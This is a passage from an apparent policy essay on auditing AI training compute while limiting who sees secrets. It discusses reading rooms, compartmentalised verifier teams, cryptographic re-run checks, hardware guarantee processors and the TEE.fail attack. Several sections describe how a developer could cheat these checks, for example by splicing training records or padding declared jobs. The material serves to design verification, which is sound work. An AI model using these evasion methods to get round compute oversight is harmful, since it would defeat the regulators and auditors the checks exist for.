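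The order also bars readers from helping to write or amend patent applications on the same subject until two years after the case ends. This keeps them from putting what they remember into a patent, which an expert could do innocently after forgetting where an idea came from. The restriction doesn't stop them from working for a competitor. In a compute check, the nearest equivalent might be a one- or two-year ban on designing training systems for another developer.

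Readers can print limited portions that they reasonably need for court papers, but can't use printing to read the code at home. If the owner objects to the amount, the readers have to justify it. Apple once asked a court to presume that anything over 30 pages was excessive and to cap the total at 250 pages or 10% of the code, whichever was greater. The court rejected these numbers as arbitrary (eDiscovery Law's *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc*, 2014). Apple was more successful in another case, where the judge banned phones and made the other side take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied (eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*). A verifier in that position would want to be sure that the developer couldn't read the notes, because they might show which discrepancy the team had noticed.

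Some lawyers think these orders have gone too far. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents* points out that a party seeking secrecy is supposed to show a specific and serious harm, but that courts often seem to forget this in source code cases. Compute checks could easily have the same problem if a developer could withhold a chip count just by calling it "proprietary".

AI companies have already worked under terms like these. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates examine its training data at its San Francisco headquarters. Futurism reported it was the first time OpenAI had shown this data to outsiders. The lawyers had to show identification, sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave their electronics outside. They could take notes but not copy any data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles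 Heat Up* (2025) says the court in the *New York Times* case allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code on similar terms, in a room disconnected from the internet.

Microsoft agreed to have its training data inspected using a secure room and a secured laptop in a *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025). Anthropic's version, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025), added a directory describing how the data was organized. A compute check needs only the number of tokens, which is much less than these companies have shown to people who were suing them. However, the companies disclosed that data under pressure from a court, and a voluntary auditor cannot ask a judge to order access.

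The *New York Times* case also shows why the host shouldn't be the only one to keep the inspectors' work. The publishers' lawyers complained that they had to redo a lot of work after data disappeared from the system OpenAI had provided. OpenAI blamed a change the publishers had requested, and said the change had removed only file names and folder structures from a temporary drive (eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*). Whoever was at fault, a compute check needs a second copy of the verifiers' notes and access log, perhaps encrypted and held by the regulator.

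### Reading rooms for model auditors

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose secure reading rooms for people who audit AI models. An auditor who can only send a model questions can't do much of the most useful work, but one with a copy of the weights could leak them. In a secure room, the auditor could work on the weights freely but take away only what they remembered. A cheaper version would be a locked-down laptop with no ports, connected only to the developer's own research system.

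Their examples are the leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. They acknowledge that neither leak came from an audit. Meta was releasing LLaMA gradually to researchers and partners, and reporting on the Mistral leak pointed to an employee of a company that had received the model for product development. The cases show that people leak weights they can copy, but they are weak evidence of how often auditors would.

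A reading room gives strong protection to checkpoints and weights, but much less to the configuration. Somebody who could write down ten bytes a second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years to copy the two terabytes of weights in the example. For the configuration, the room mostly prevents wholesale copying. Visitors can still memorise the best ideas, so the developer has to care who goes in.

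Volkov and colleagues leave for later a proper estimate of what the room would cost and how much it would slow auditors down. They expect shared rooms in universities and AI hubs to be affordable, and also suggest temporary ones. The Defense Department already accredits temporary rooms for special access work, normally for up to 12 months. A compute check would need one for a few weeks, but a team re-running part of the training would also need the room connected to a great many chips.

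### OpenAI's internal limits

Restricting auditors' access makes less sense if the developer's own staff can read everything. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had adopted a policy of "information tenting", which limited who could work on sensitive projects and where they could discuss them. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, reports that the company also installed fingerprint scanners and blocked unapproved connections to the outside internet. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, attributes the measures to OpenAI's belief that Chinese rivals were stealing its advances.

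In a later Reuters report, which NDTV carried in autumn 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. The company kept most of its code in a single repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' accounts and reached the repository.

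OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one doesn't contain the weights or critical details of its models. Both accounts can be true, since a company can restrict access to its weights and a few special projects while leaving a good deal of useful engineering open to anyone who can log in. The five sources are anonymous, and it isn't clear how much of the looser access remained after the 2025 changes.

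OpenAI can build a small compartment when it has to. After a court ordered it to keep users' deleted chats for the *New York Times* case, OpenAI said it stored them separately and gave access only to a small, audited legal and security team.

Suppose that 1,000 employees can read the training configuration. Adding three verifiers increases the number of readers by 0.3%, so withholding the file from them does almost nothing for secrecy. There are still good reasons to limit what verifiers see. A verifier may work for a rival next month, whereas an employee would have to resign first. Limits also reduce what a thief can read by hijacking a verifier's account, even if the verifier is honest. But a developer's treatment of its own staff is a fair benchmark. If any engineer can open a file, the developer should have to explain why a verifier who needs it can't.

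### Ten verifiers and six items

Ten people are checking the 90-day run. If each of them sees all six items, from the cluster layout to the final weights, there are 60 cases of a person having seen an item. The lead could instead split the team. Four people see the chip inventory and the logs, three see the training configuration and token counts, and two see the checkpoints and weights. The lead sees only their results:

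exposures = (4 × 2) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 0) = 18

That is a 70% reduction, but it is calculated as if a chip list and a set of weights were equally valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking whatever they have seen. If ten people hold the weights, the chance that the weights leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If two people hold them, it is 2.0%. But the chance that something leaks only falls from 9.6% to 8.6% (1 − 0.99⁹), because nine people still hold a secret of some kind. Compartments therefore make a leak smaller but not much less likely.

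Dividing access also separates the items a rival would need together to continue the training run. Nobody on the divided team has seen all of them, whereas all ten people on the undivided team have.

The division depends on the method, though. The compute calculations don't use checkpoints or weights, so if nobody is going to re-run any training, the two people with access to those aren't needed and the total falls to 14. If those two do re-run part of the training, they also need the configuration. That brings the total to 20 and again gives two people the most valuable combination, so they are the ones to choose most carefully.

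### A gap that nobody can explain

The four-person hardware team estimates 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the three-person model team estimates 2.0 × 10²⁶. The lower estimate is 35% below the higher one, which exceeds the 30% margin the EU allows.

The gap could have several innocent explanations. To save memory, developers often make the chips repeat the forward pass during training. That takes about two more operations per parameter for each token, so the hardware may have done eight where the formula counts six. Counting eight would raise the model team's figure to 2.7 × 10²⁶ and still leave a gap. The developer may also have generated synthetic data on the same chips, or discarded a month of failed training and left its tokens out of the count. Utilisation might have been 26% instead of 40%. A less innocent possibility is that the developer trained a second model and did not declare it.

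Neither team can tell which of these is true. The hardware team can see that the chips were busy, but doesn't know what the job names in the logs mean. The model team would recognise the jobs but can't see the logs. The lead knows only that the totals disagree. If one person had read both sets of records, she might have found the answer in an afternoon.

The 9/11 Commission made a similar criticism of American intelligence in its 2004 report. By March 2000 the CIA had information that one future hijacker held a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't get them onto a watchlist until August 2001. When an FBI agent investigating an earlier al-Qaeda attack then asked to join the search for one of the men, a colleague told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases forbade it. The commission concluded that everyone involved had been confused about the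 rules and that the agent could have joined the search.

The 9/11 Commission argued that need to know assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Officials also risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The commission wanted a culture of "need to share" instead.

Defenders of need-to-know rules usually cite the case of Chelsea Manning. As agencies shared more information after 2001, the State Department made its diplomatic cables available on a military network. Manning, a junior army analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in 2010. Very few of them could have been relevant to her job. The State Department then cut the network off from its cable database, and in 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to improve safeguards on their computer networks while continuing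 to share information.

The commission still wanted to limit access to some information. It wanted agencies to write reports so that many people could read the main facts, and to keep sources and methods separate. A reader who needed more could ask for it, and the system would record the request. This is quite close to dividing information into compartments, but with a better way to request access.

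How far its criticism applies to a compute check depends on what the team is looking for. A team checking a declared run knows in advance what it needs, because the formulas list the inputs. Strict compartments are reasonable there, except when the answers disagree. In a search for undeclared training, nobody can know beforehand which log entry or delivery note will matter. A team that divided the evidence too finely could miss the run altogether, so at least one or two people should be able to see all of it.

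### Joint access to the disputed item

For a declared run, the exception could be a short period of joint access that covers only the records in dispute. It might work like this:

1. Both teams submit their totals, with margins of error, before either learns the other's answer. Otherwise one might be tempted to adjust its assumptions until the figures match.
2. The lead asks whether the gap matters. If the only question is whether the run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, both teams say yes and nobody needs to open another file. If the developer declared 2.0 × 10²⁶ and the check is about accuracy, the gap matters a great deal.
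3. The lead narrows it down with questions that have short answers, such as the dates each team's records cover. Perhaps the logs show 90 days of work, but the token count rose on only 58 of them. The dispute is then about the other 32 days.
4. The lead writes a request that names those records, one person from each team, the reason, and the date on which their access will end. The access officer decides. If either person is a foreign national, the developer also checks whether export law allows it.
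5. The two of them read the records together in the reading room, with an engineer on call who can explain the job names. The log shows every file they open, and the regulator gets a copy of it.
6. They give the lead an agreed explanation in as little detail as will settle the matter. Their access then closes.

If the missing days turn out to be a failed experiment, the lead needs to know that the developer discarded 32 days of training, but not what the developer was trying to do. Whoever wrote the rule should decide whether discarded work counts toward the total. The session raises the number of exposures from 18 to 20, and both new exposures are limited to part of one item.

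The developer may refuse a request for access. The California court order is a good starting point for an appeals process, since it requires the side that opposes disclosure to prove that the harm outweighs the need. But it allows 14 days for an objection and seven more for talks before a judge receives the request, and a team with a month to report can't wait that long. A contract could allow two working days for the developer to refuse in writing and suggest another way to answer the question, two more for the sides to talk, and three for a decision by an outside expert whom both sides chose before the audit began. The expert might have to look at the records in private, which would expose them to one more person but quickly end most refusals made without good reason.

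If the developer loses and still refuses, a private auditor can't force it to comply. The auditor can report the gap and the refusal, and a regulator could adopt a rule that the higher total stands until the developer explains the difference. A developer that really used 2.0 × 10²⁶ would then have a good reason to open the records. This is somewhat unfair, because the 32 days might contain a secret that is unrelated to compute and worth more than the penalty. The outside expert is there partly for that case. She could read the records and tell the team only whether they account for the gap.

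### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

Dividing the items also leaves the problem of aggregation, in which facts that are harmless separately become sensitive when someone combines them. A 2009 US executive order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something damaging that none of them reveals alone.

Compute figures combine unusually easily because they are linked by a formula. Suppose a developer has published its token count, 52 trillion, but keeps the number of parameters secret. An auditor then publishes the exact training compute. Any reader can work out the secret:

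parameters ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 5.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 10¹²

The auditor has printed one number that looks harmless and given away the size of the model. The wording of the report decides how much a rival learns:

| What the published report says | What a rival who knows the token count can work out |
|---|---|
| The declared total, which stays confidential, is accurate to within 30% | Nothing about the model's size |
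| The run used more than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 32 billion parameters |
| The run used between 2.2 and 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Between 0.7 and 1.3 trillion parameters |
| The run used 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About a trillion parameters |

For a mixture-of-experts model, these would be active parameters, so the rival would still not know the model's full size. Most legal thresholds require only the second statement, which reveals almost nothing about a frontier model. A regulator that wants the exact total can get it in a confidential annex.

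The same arithmetic applies inside the team. A lead who receives two totals learns fairly little, but one who also asks for the token count can calculate the parameter count without opening the configuration. Team members should therefore give the lead their results but not the inputs, unless there is a dispute.

Auditors also accumulate sensitive knowledge over time. An audit firm that checks three developers in a year will know which of them gets the highest utilisation from its chips, and perhaps why. None of the three could legally learn that about the other two. The firm could use separate teams for each client and keep their files apart, but all three clients will want its most experienced people. The Defense Department has faced a similar problem with retired generals and senior officials, whom it sometimes invites back for their expertise. Its manual says that what they see shouldn't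 give them or their employers a competitive advantage. That is hard to enforce, and a firm that audits the whole industry will probably need a rule on how soon its staff can move from one client to the next.

An audit contract adapted from a court order should change one clause. The California model order protects summaries and compilations of secret material as well as the material itself. That makes sense in a lawsuit because the judge still gives a public verdict, but an audit's finding is itself a summary of secret material, so a developer could use the clause to suppress it. The contract should say in advance that the auditor may publish whether the claim was accurate, the margin of error, which of the six items the team saw, and what the developer refused to show.

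## Technical methods that reduce what people must see

The two people who settled the disputed 32 days in the last section had to read the developer's records. Software could check some of those records instead. The developer would load its checkpoints and logs into a machine that both sides trust, and the verifier would see only the result of the check. Researchers have built parts of such a system for small models, but the versions that might satisfy two rival governments are mostly still designs.

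### Re-running a few minutes of a training run

The method depends on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code, often 32 bytes, calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer can therefore commit to a file's contents by handing over its hash, without showing the file.

*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for scientists who want to check each other's training runs, gives a fairly complete procedure. Adapted to the 90-day example run, it might go like this:

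1. Commit. The developer divides the run into 12,960 segments of ten minutes. For each one it saves the weights and optimizer state at the start, a list of the data used, and the weights at the end. It hashes all of these, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single one, the root of a "Merkle tree", stands for the whole set. The verifier receives the root. The developer commits to its job logs in the same way.
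2. Draw. The verifier picks 20 segments with a random number that did not exist when the developer committed, so the developer couldn't have prepared only those 20. *SciCheck* suggests taking the number from the next block of a public ledger.
3. Open. The developer copies the files for the 20 segments into the trusted cluster, where software confirms that their hashes lead to the root. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme for companies that train models to order, relies on this step to stop a company from swapping files once it knows which ones the verifier wants.
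4. Re-run. The cluster loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the ten minutes of training and compares the result with the committed end weights. Chips may round numbers slightly differently each time, so the two need not match exactly. *SciCheck* measures the gap against how far the weights moved during the segment.
5. Report. The software makes the model calculation and compares the result with the chip-hours in the logs. It releases a pass or fail and the total. If the exact total would give away the model's size, it can say only whether the run exceeded the limit.

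| Step | What the verifier's staff see | What the cluster's operators see |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | One hash | Nothing |
| Draw | The numbers of the chosen segments | The same numbers |
| Open | Whether the hashes match | Encrypted files arriving |
| Re-run | Nothing until it finishes | Equipment faults and progress |
| Report | Pass or fail, and the total | The same result |

The developer's own staff see only what they could see already, so the remaining risk of exposure lies in the cluster. Baker and colleagues divide control of the cluster between the verifier and the developer. The verifier supplies the chips, guards them against tampering and runs them. The developer controls the room around them, and its guards search the operators as they leave, watch what appears on the screens, and limit how much data leaves. A metal enclosure could block radio signals. Someone could still bribe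 a guard, but developers already run that risk in their own data centres.

Re-running 20 segments would take about 333,000 chip-hours, or 0.15% of the original run. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could do it in two weeks. Storing the checkpoints is harder. With its optimizer state, each checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model might fill 14 terabytes, so the full set would need about 181,000 terabytes. At the price Baker and colleagues quote for drives, $90 for two terabytes, that would cost about $8 million. A frontier developer could afford this, but it would also have to keep thousands of extra copies of its most valuable secret. *SciCheck* lets the scientist delete the checkpoints that the verifier hasn't drawn after each pass through the data. Training a large language model may involve only one pass, so a daily draw would work better and would leave about 144 checkpoints waiting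 at any time.

Checkpoints are also so large that hashing one at a gigabyte a second would take almost four hours, while the next is due ten minutes later. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) solves this by splitting the data into chunks, hashing them in parallel on the AI chips, and combining the results.

### How a developer could cheat the re-run

Twenty segments are plenty if the developer has spread its lie evenly. If a third of the records are false, the chance of drawing at least one of them is:

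1 − (2/3)²⁰ ≈ 99.97%

A cleverer developer would cut 4,320 consecutive segments out of the record and join the two ends. That also hides a third of the run, but only one of the remaining 8,640 segments, the one at the join, is false. An audit that draws 20 segments would include it about once in 430 audits. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar "glue-ing" attack, which joins pieces of different runs. They recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the weights. Trusted software would then have to examine each checkpoint before the developer deleted it.

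The developer could also submit a "training" program that only copies in finished weights hidden in the data, or it could choose data that steer the model towards weights it already has. Starting from random weights and shuffling the data into an order the developer can't choose makes this much harder. But nobody can shuffle reinforcement learning data in advance, because the data are generated during training. Researchers have also tested these defences in only a few experiments.

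A developer hiding an undeclared run would exaggerate what its declared jobs used, so that no chip-hours seemed to be missing. It might claim to have run one job three times, for example. Software can look for near-duplicates among the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues expect more difficulty detecting code that contains pointless calculations the chips never performed.

Someone may therefore have to read the code, as the inspectors in Scher and Thiergart's proposal would. An AI model could read it instead, inside the cluster, and the operators could then wipe the model's memory, which isn't possible with a human inspector. It is unclear when AI models will be reliable enough for this. If a check fails, people also need to find out why, and each further question they ask reveals a little more information.

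### Signed records, sealed chips and mathematical proofs

Re-running segments tests the declared run but reveals little about what the same chips did for the rest of the year. Several other methods would gather evidence on the chips themselves or replace the trusted cluster.

| Method | What it could prove about compute | What it hides | Maturity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed usage records | How much work each chip did and which chips worked together | Weights, data and code | Limited versions exist | Possibly new chips |
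| Confidential computing | That an agreed program calculated the total from the developer's files | Everything except the program's output | On sale, with known weaknesses | Low if the chips already have it |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | That a run stayed below a limit | The exact total, weights, data and code | Proposed design | Perhaps 5–10% of the chip's price |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That the developer did the committed calculation correctly | Everything except the claim itself | Small models only | Far more computing than the training |

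*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that would report the amount of compute and the layout of the cluster without giving auditors the weights. Baker and colleagues outline a way to stop developers from leaving out jobs. Software that the chip's owner can't replace would sign a certificate for every job and keep a running count, so a missing certificate would show. But if the chips on the market can't protect their signing keys, owners would have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that four million high-end chips, roughly the number shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

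Confidential computing is the only one of the four that customers can readily buy. The processor encrypts a program's memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and signs a statement of which program ran. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, but the pilot tested a model's safety, not its compute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the feature did not yet work across several AI chips at once. Nvidia has since announced a version that covers a rack of 72 chips, but the example run used 100,000.

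Confidential computing has a poor security record for a check on developers who have physical access to the servers. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's versions and related security hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they tapped a server's memory with less than $1,000 of equipment and extracted secret signing keys. With such keys, they could forge the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. Chip makers generally don't promise that their products will withstand physical attacks like this, and a developer under audit has unsupervised access to its servers all year.

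Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are meant to withstand physical tampering. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would check everything going in and out. Opening the case would erase the secret keys and could destroy the AI chip. The processors could combine their records into a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" without revealing the exact total.

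In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Most of that time has passed, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described a proposed architecture in April 2026. Limited funding may be part of the reason, since Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024. The cost per chip is also a guess. If the security added 5% to the price of a $30,000 chip, it would add $150 million to the cost of a site with 100,000 chips.

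Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for special hardware. The developer produces a mathematical proof that it did a calculation correctly, and the verifier can check the proof without learning the inputs. However, producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Kaizen, a system that cryptographers published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with ten million parameters, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. The model in the example is 100,000 times larger and would need many thousands of steps. Even if proofs took little computation, they would cover only the calculations that the developer chose to declare.

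A fifth approach monitors the traffic between a data centre and the outside world rather than the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would hash all of this traffic. The verifier would receive only the hashes and could later demand that the developer replay the matching data in a secure facility. A simple optical splitter on the verifier's line would let the developer confirm that only hashes were leaving. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

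Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team should be able to build a demonstration device in a few months, which makes it one of the cheaper ideas to develop, but they haven't built one yet. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out of the data centre through the monitored cables, but it wouldn't stop the run itself. The site would still need cameras or guards to make sure that there were no other cables and that nobody left with a drive.

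Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that needs no access to code. Engineers could put the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything else. The groups could still answer customers' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but they couldn't efficiently share a large training run. An inspector could then check a site's claim that it does no training by looking at the cables instead of the logs.

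### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine methods like these into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | Source of evidence | People who need access |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records signed by the chips | Reviewers of chip designs and factories |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Installers and inspectors of the taps |
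| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, combined with re-running | Installers, inspectors and trusted-cluster operators |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report violations | Officials who meet the employees |
| Interviews | Answers to agreed questions | Interviewers |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Intelligence officers, usually without the host's consent |

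The last three layers need little new technology, so governments could use them soonest. A developer can probably get around the first three until engineers solve a long list of problems. The human layers fail if the people involved are few and loyal, but frontier models have needed many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. These numbers could fall as AI does more of the work.

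One version of the whistleblower programme would let a verifier use what a developer's staff know without learning it. The developer puts its declaration on a computer in a guarded room, and an engineer who worked on the run reads the part about her own work. Representatives of both sides are present, but neither can see her screen. The verifier takes away only a hash, to confirm that the declaration matches the one the developer made elsewhere. If the declaration lists 35 trillion tokens and she remembers 52 trillion, she can report the difference through a confidential channel. This seems a better first step than giving an outsider the file because it doesn't expose the configuration to anyone new, though it relies on the engineer being brave enough to report her employer.

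### Who inspects the verifying hardware?

The technical layers reduce the number of people who read secrets, but they add people who design, make, install and inspect the equipment. A dishonest engineer could do more harm than an auditor who leaks one developer's job logs, because a flaw planted in a guarantee processor could expose every model trained on that type of chip or falsify every compute total the processor produces.

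Aarne and Petrie (2025) plan for this threat in *Part III* of the FlexHEG series. They would check factory staff for links to intelligence agencies, keep a representative of each major bloc on site, and have inspectors take apart about one in 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But they also note that stealing a powerful model might require only one bad device, which the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of catching. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad devices, inspectors would need to take apart about a quarter of everything the factory made.

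The background checks for inspectors sound like those for a security clearance, although a new guarantee processor contains no secrets. An inspector can examine the device before anyone has loaded a model onto it, so she may never see any model weights. Need-to-know rules therefore don't help much here, yet she needs to be more trustworthy than the auditor she replaces.

Export law may also be an obstacle, since foreign inspectors would see detailed chip designs instead of job logs. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers may have to strip chips layer by layer and scan them under an electron microscope to look for hidden circuits. A team that did this to an advanced AI chip would see much of what its maker keeps from competitors. The team might still miss something, since Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and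 manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

Few people are qualified to look for flaws planted in hardware, and those best able to find such flaws could also plant them most easily. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at finding ways to attack hardware. Another academic estimated that Europe has 200 or more researchers.

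Supporters of these devices reasonably reply that a few people inspecting an open design are easier to vet than many people reading secrets. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be fully open source, so researchers in any country could look for flaws without a clearance. Published designs are also exempt from the export rules. One review of a design covers every data centre that uses it, whereas human auditors have to read new records for every run. Each side can also send its own inspectors, so the American government doesn't have to rely on a Chinese engineer's examination of a device.

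Aarne and Petrie take this further with a design that runs every instruction through two processors, one made by each bloc, and locks the device if their outputs differ. An attacker would then have to corrupt both processors. The duplication might, for example, increase overhead from 5% to 10%. Both sides would still have to be satisfied with the case around the processors, and physical defences are harder to prove secure than software or chip logic.

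The reply is convincing for the design but less so for the millions of copies made from it. Anyone can read an open design, but a developer can't learn from it whether the device in its own server matches. Petrie and colleagues would also have the processors install new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months, so somebody has to review each update and control the key that approves it. There might be only a dozen such people, and they would be worth vetting very carefully. But a mistake in vetting one of them could affect every site at once, whereas a mistake in vetting an ordinary auditor usually affects only the sites he visits.

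### Undeclared chips

This equipment can't provide information about clusters where it isn't installed. A government could keep a stock of older chips without guarantee processors, or secretly make new ones. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres, because very few companies make advanced chips and secret sites may be hard to find. Inspectors would still have to visit data centres, starting with those that governments declare. They would match serial numbers against sales records and check that the chips hadn't moved since the last visit.

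Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing another practice from nuclear inspectors, who visit plants during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Similar visits to a data centre could rule out a second hall behind a false wall. The inspectors would need the building plans, a list of serial numbers and someone to open the doors, but no access to anything stored on the chips.
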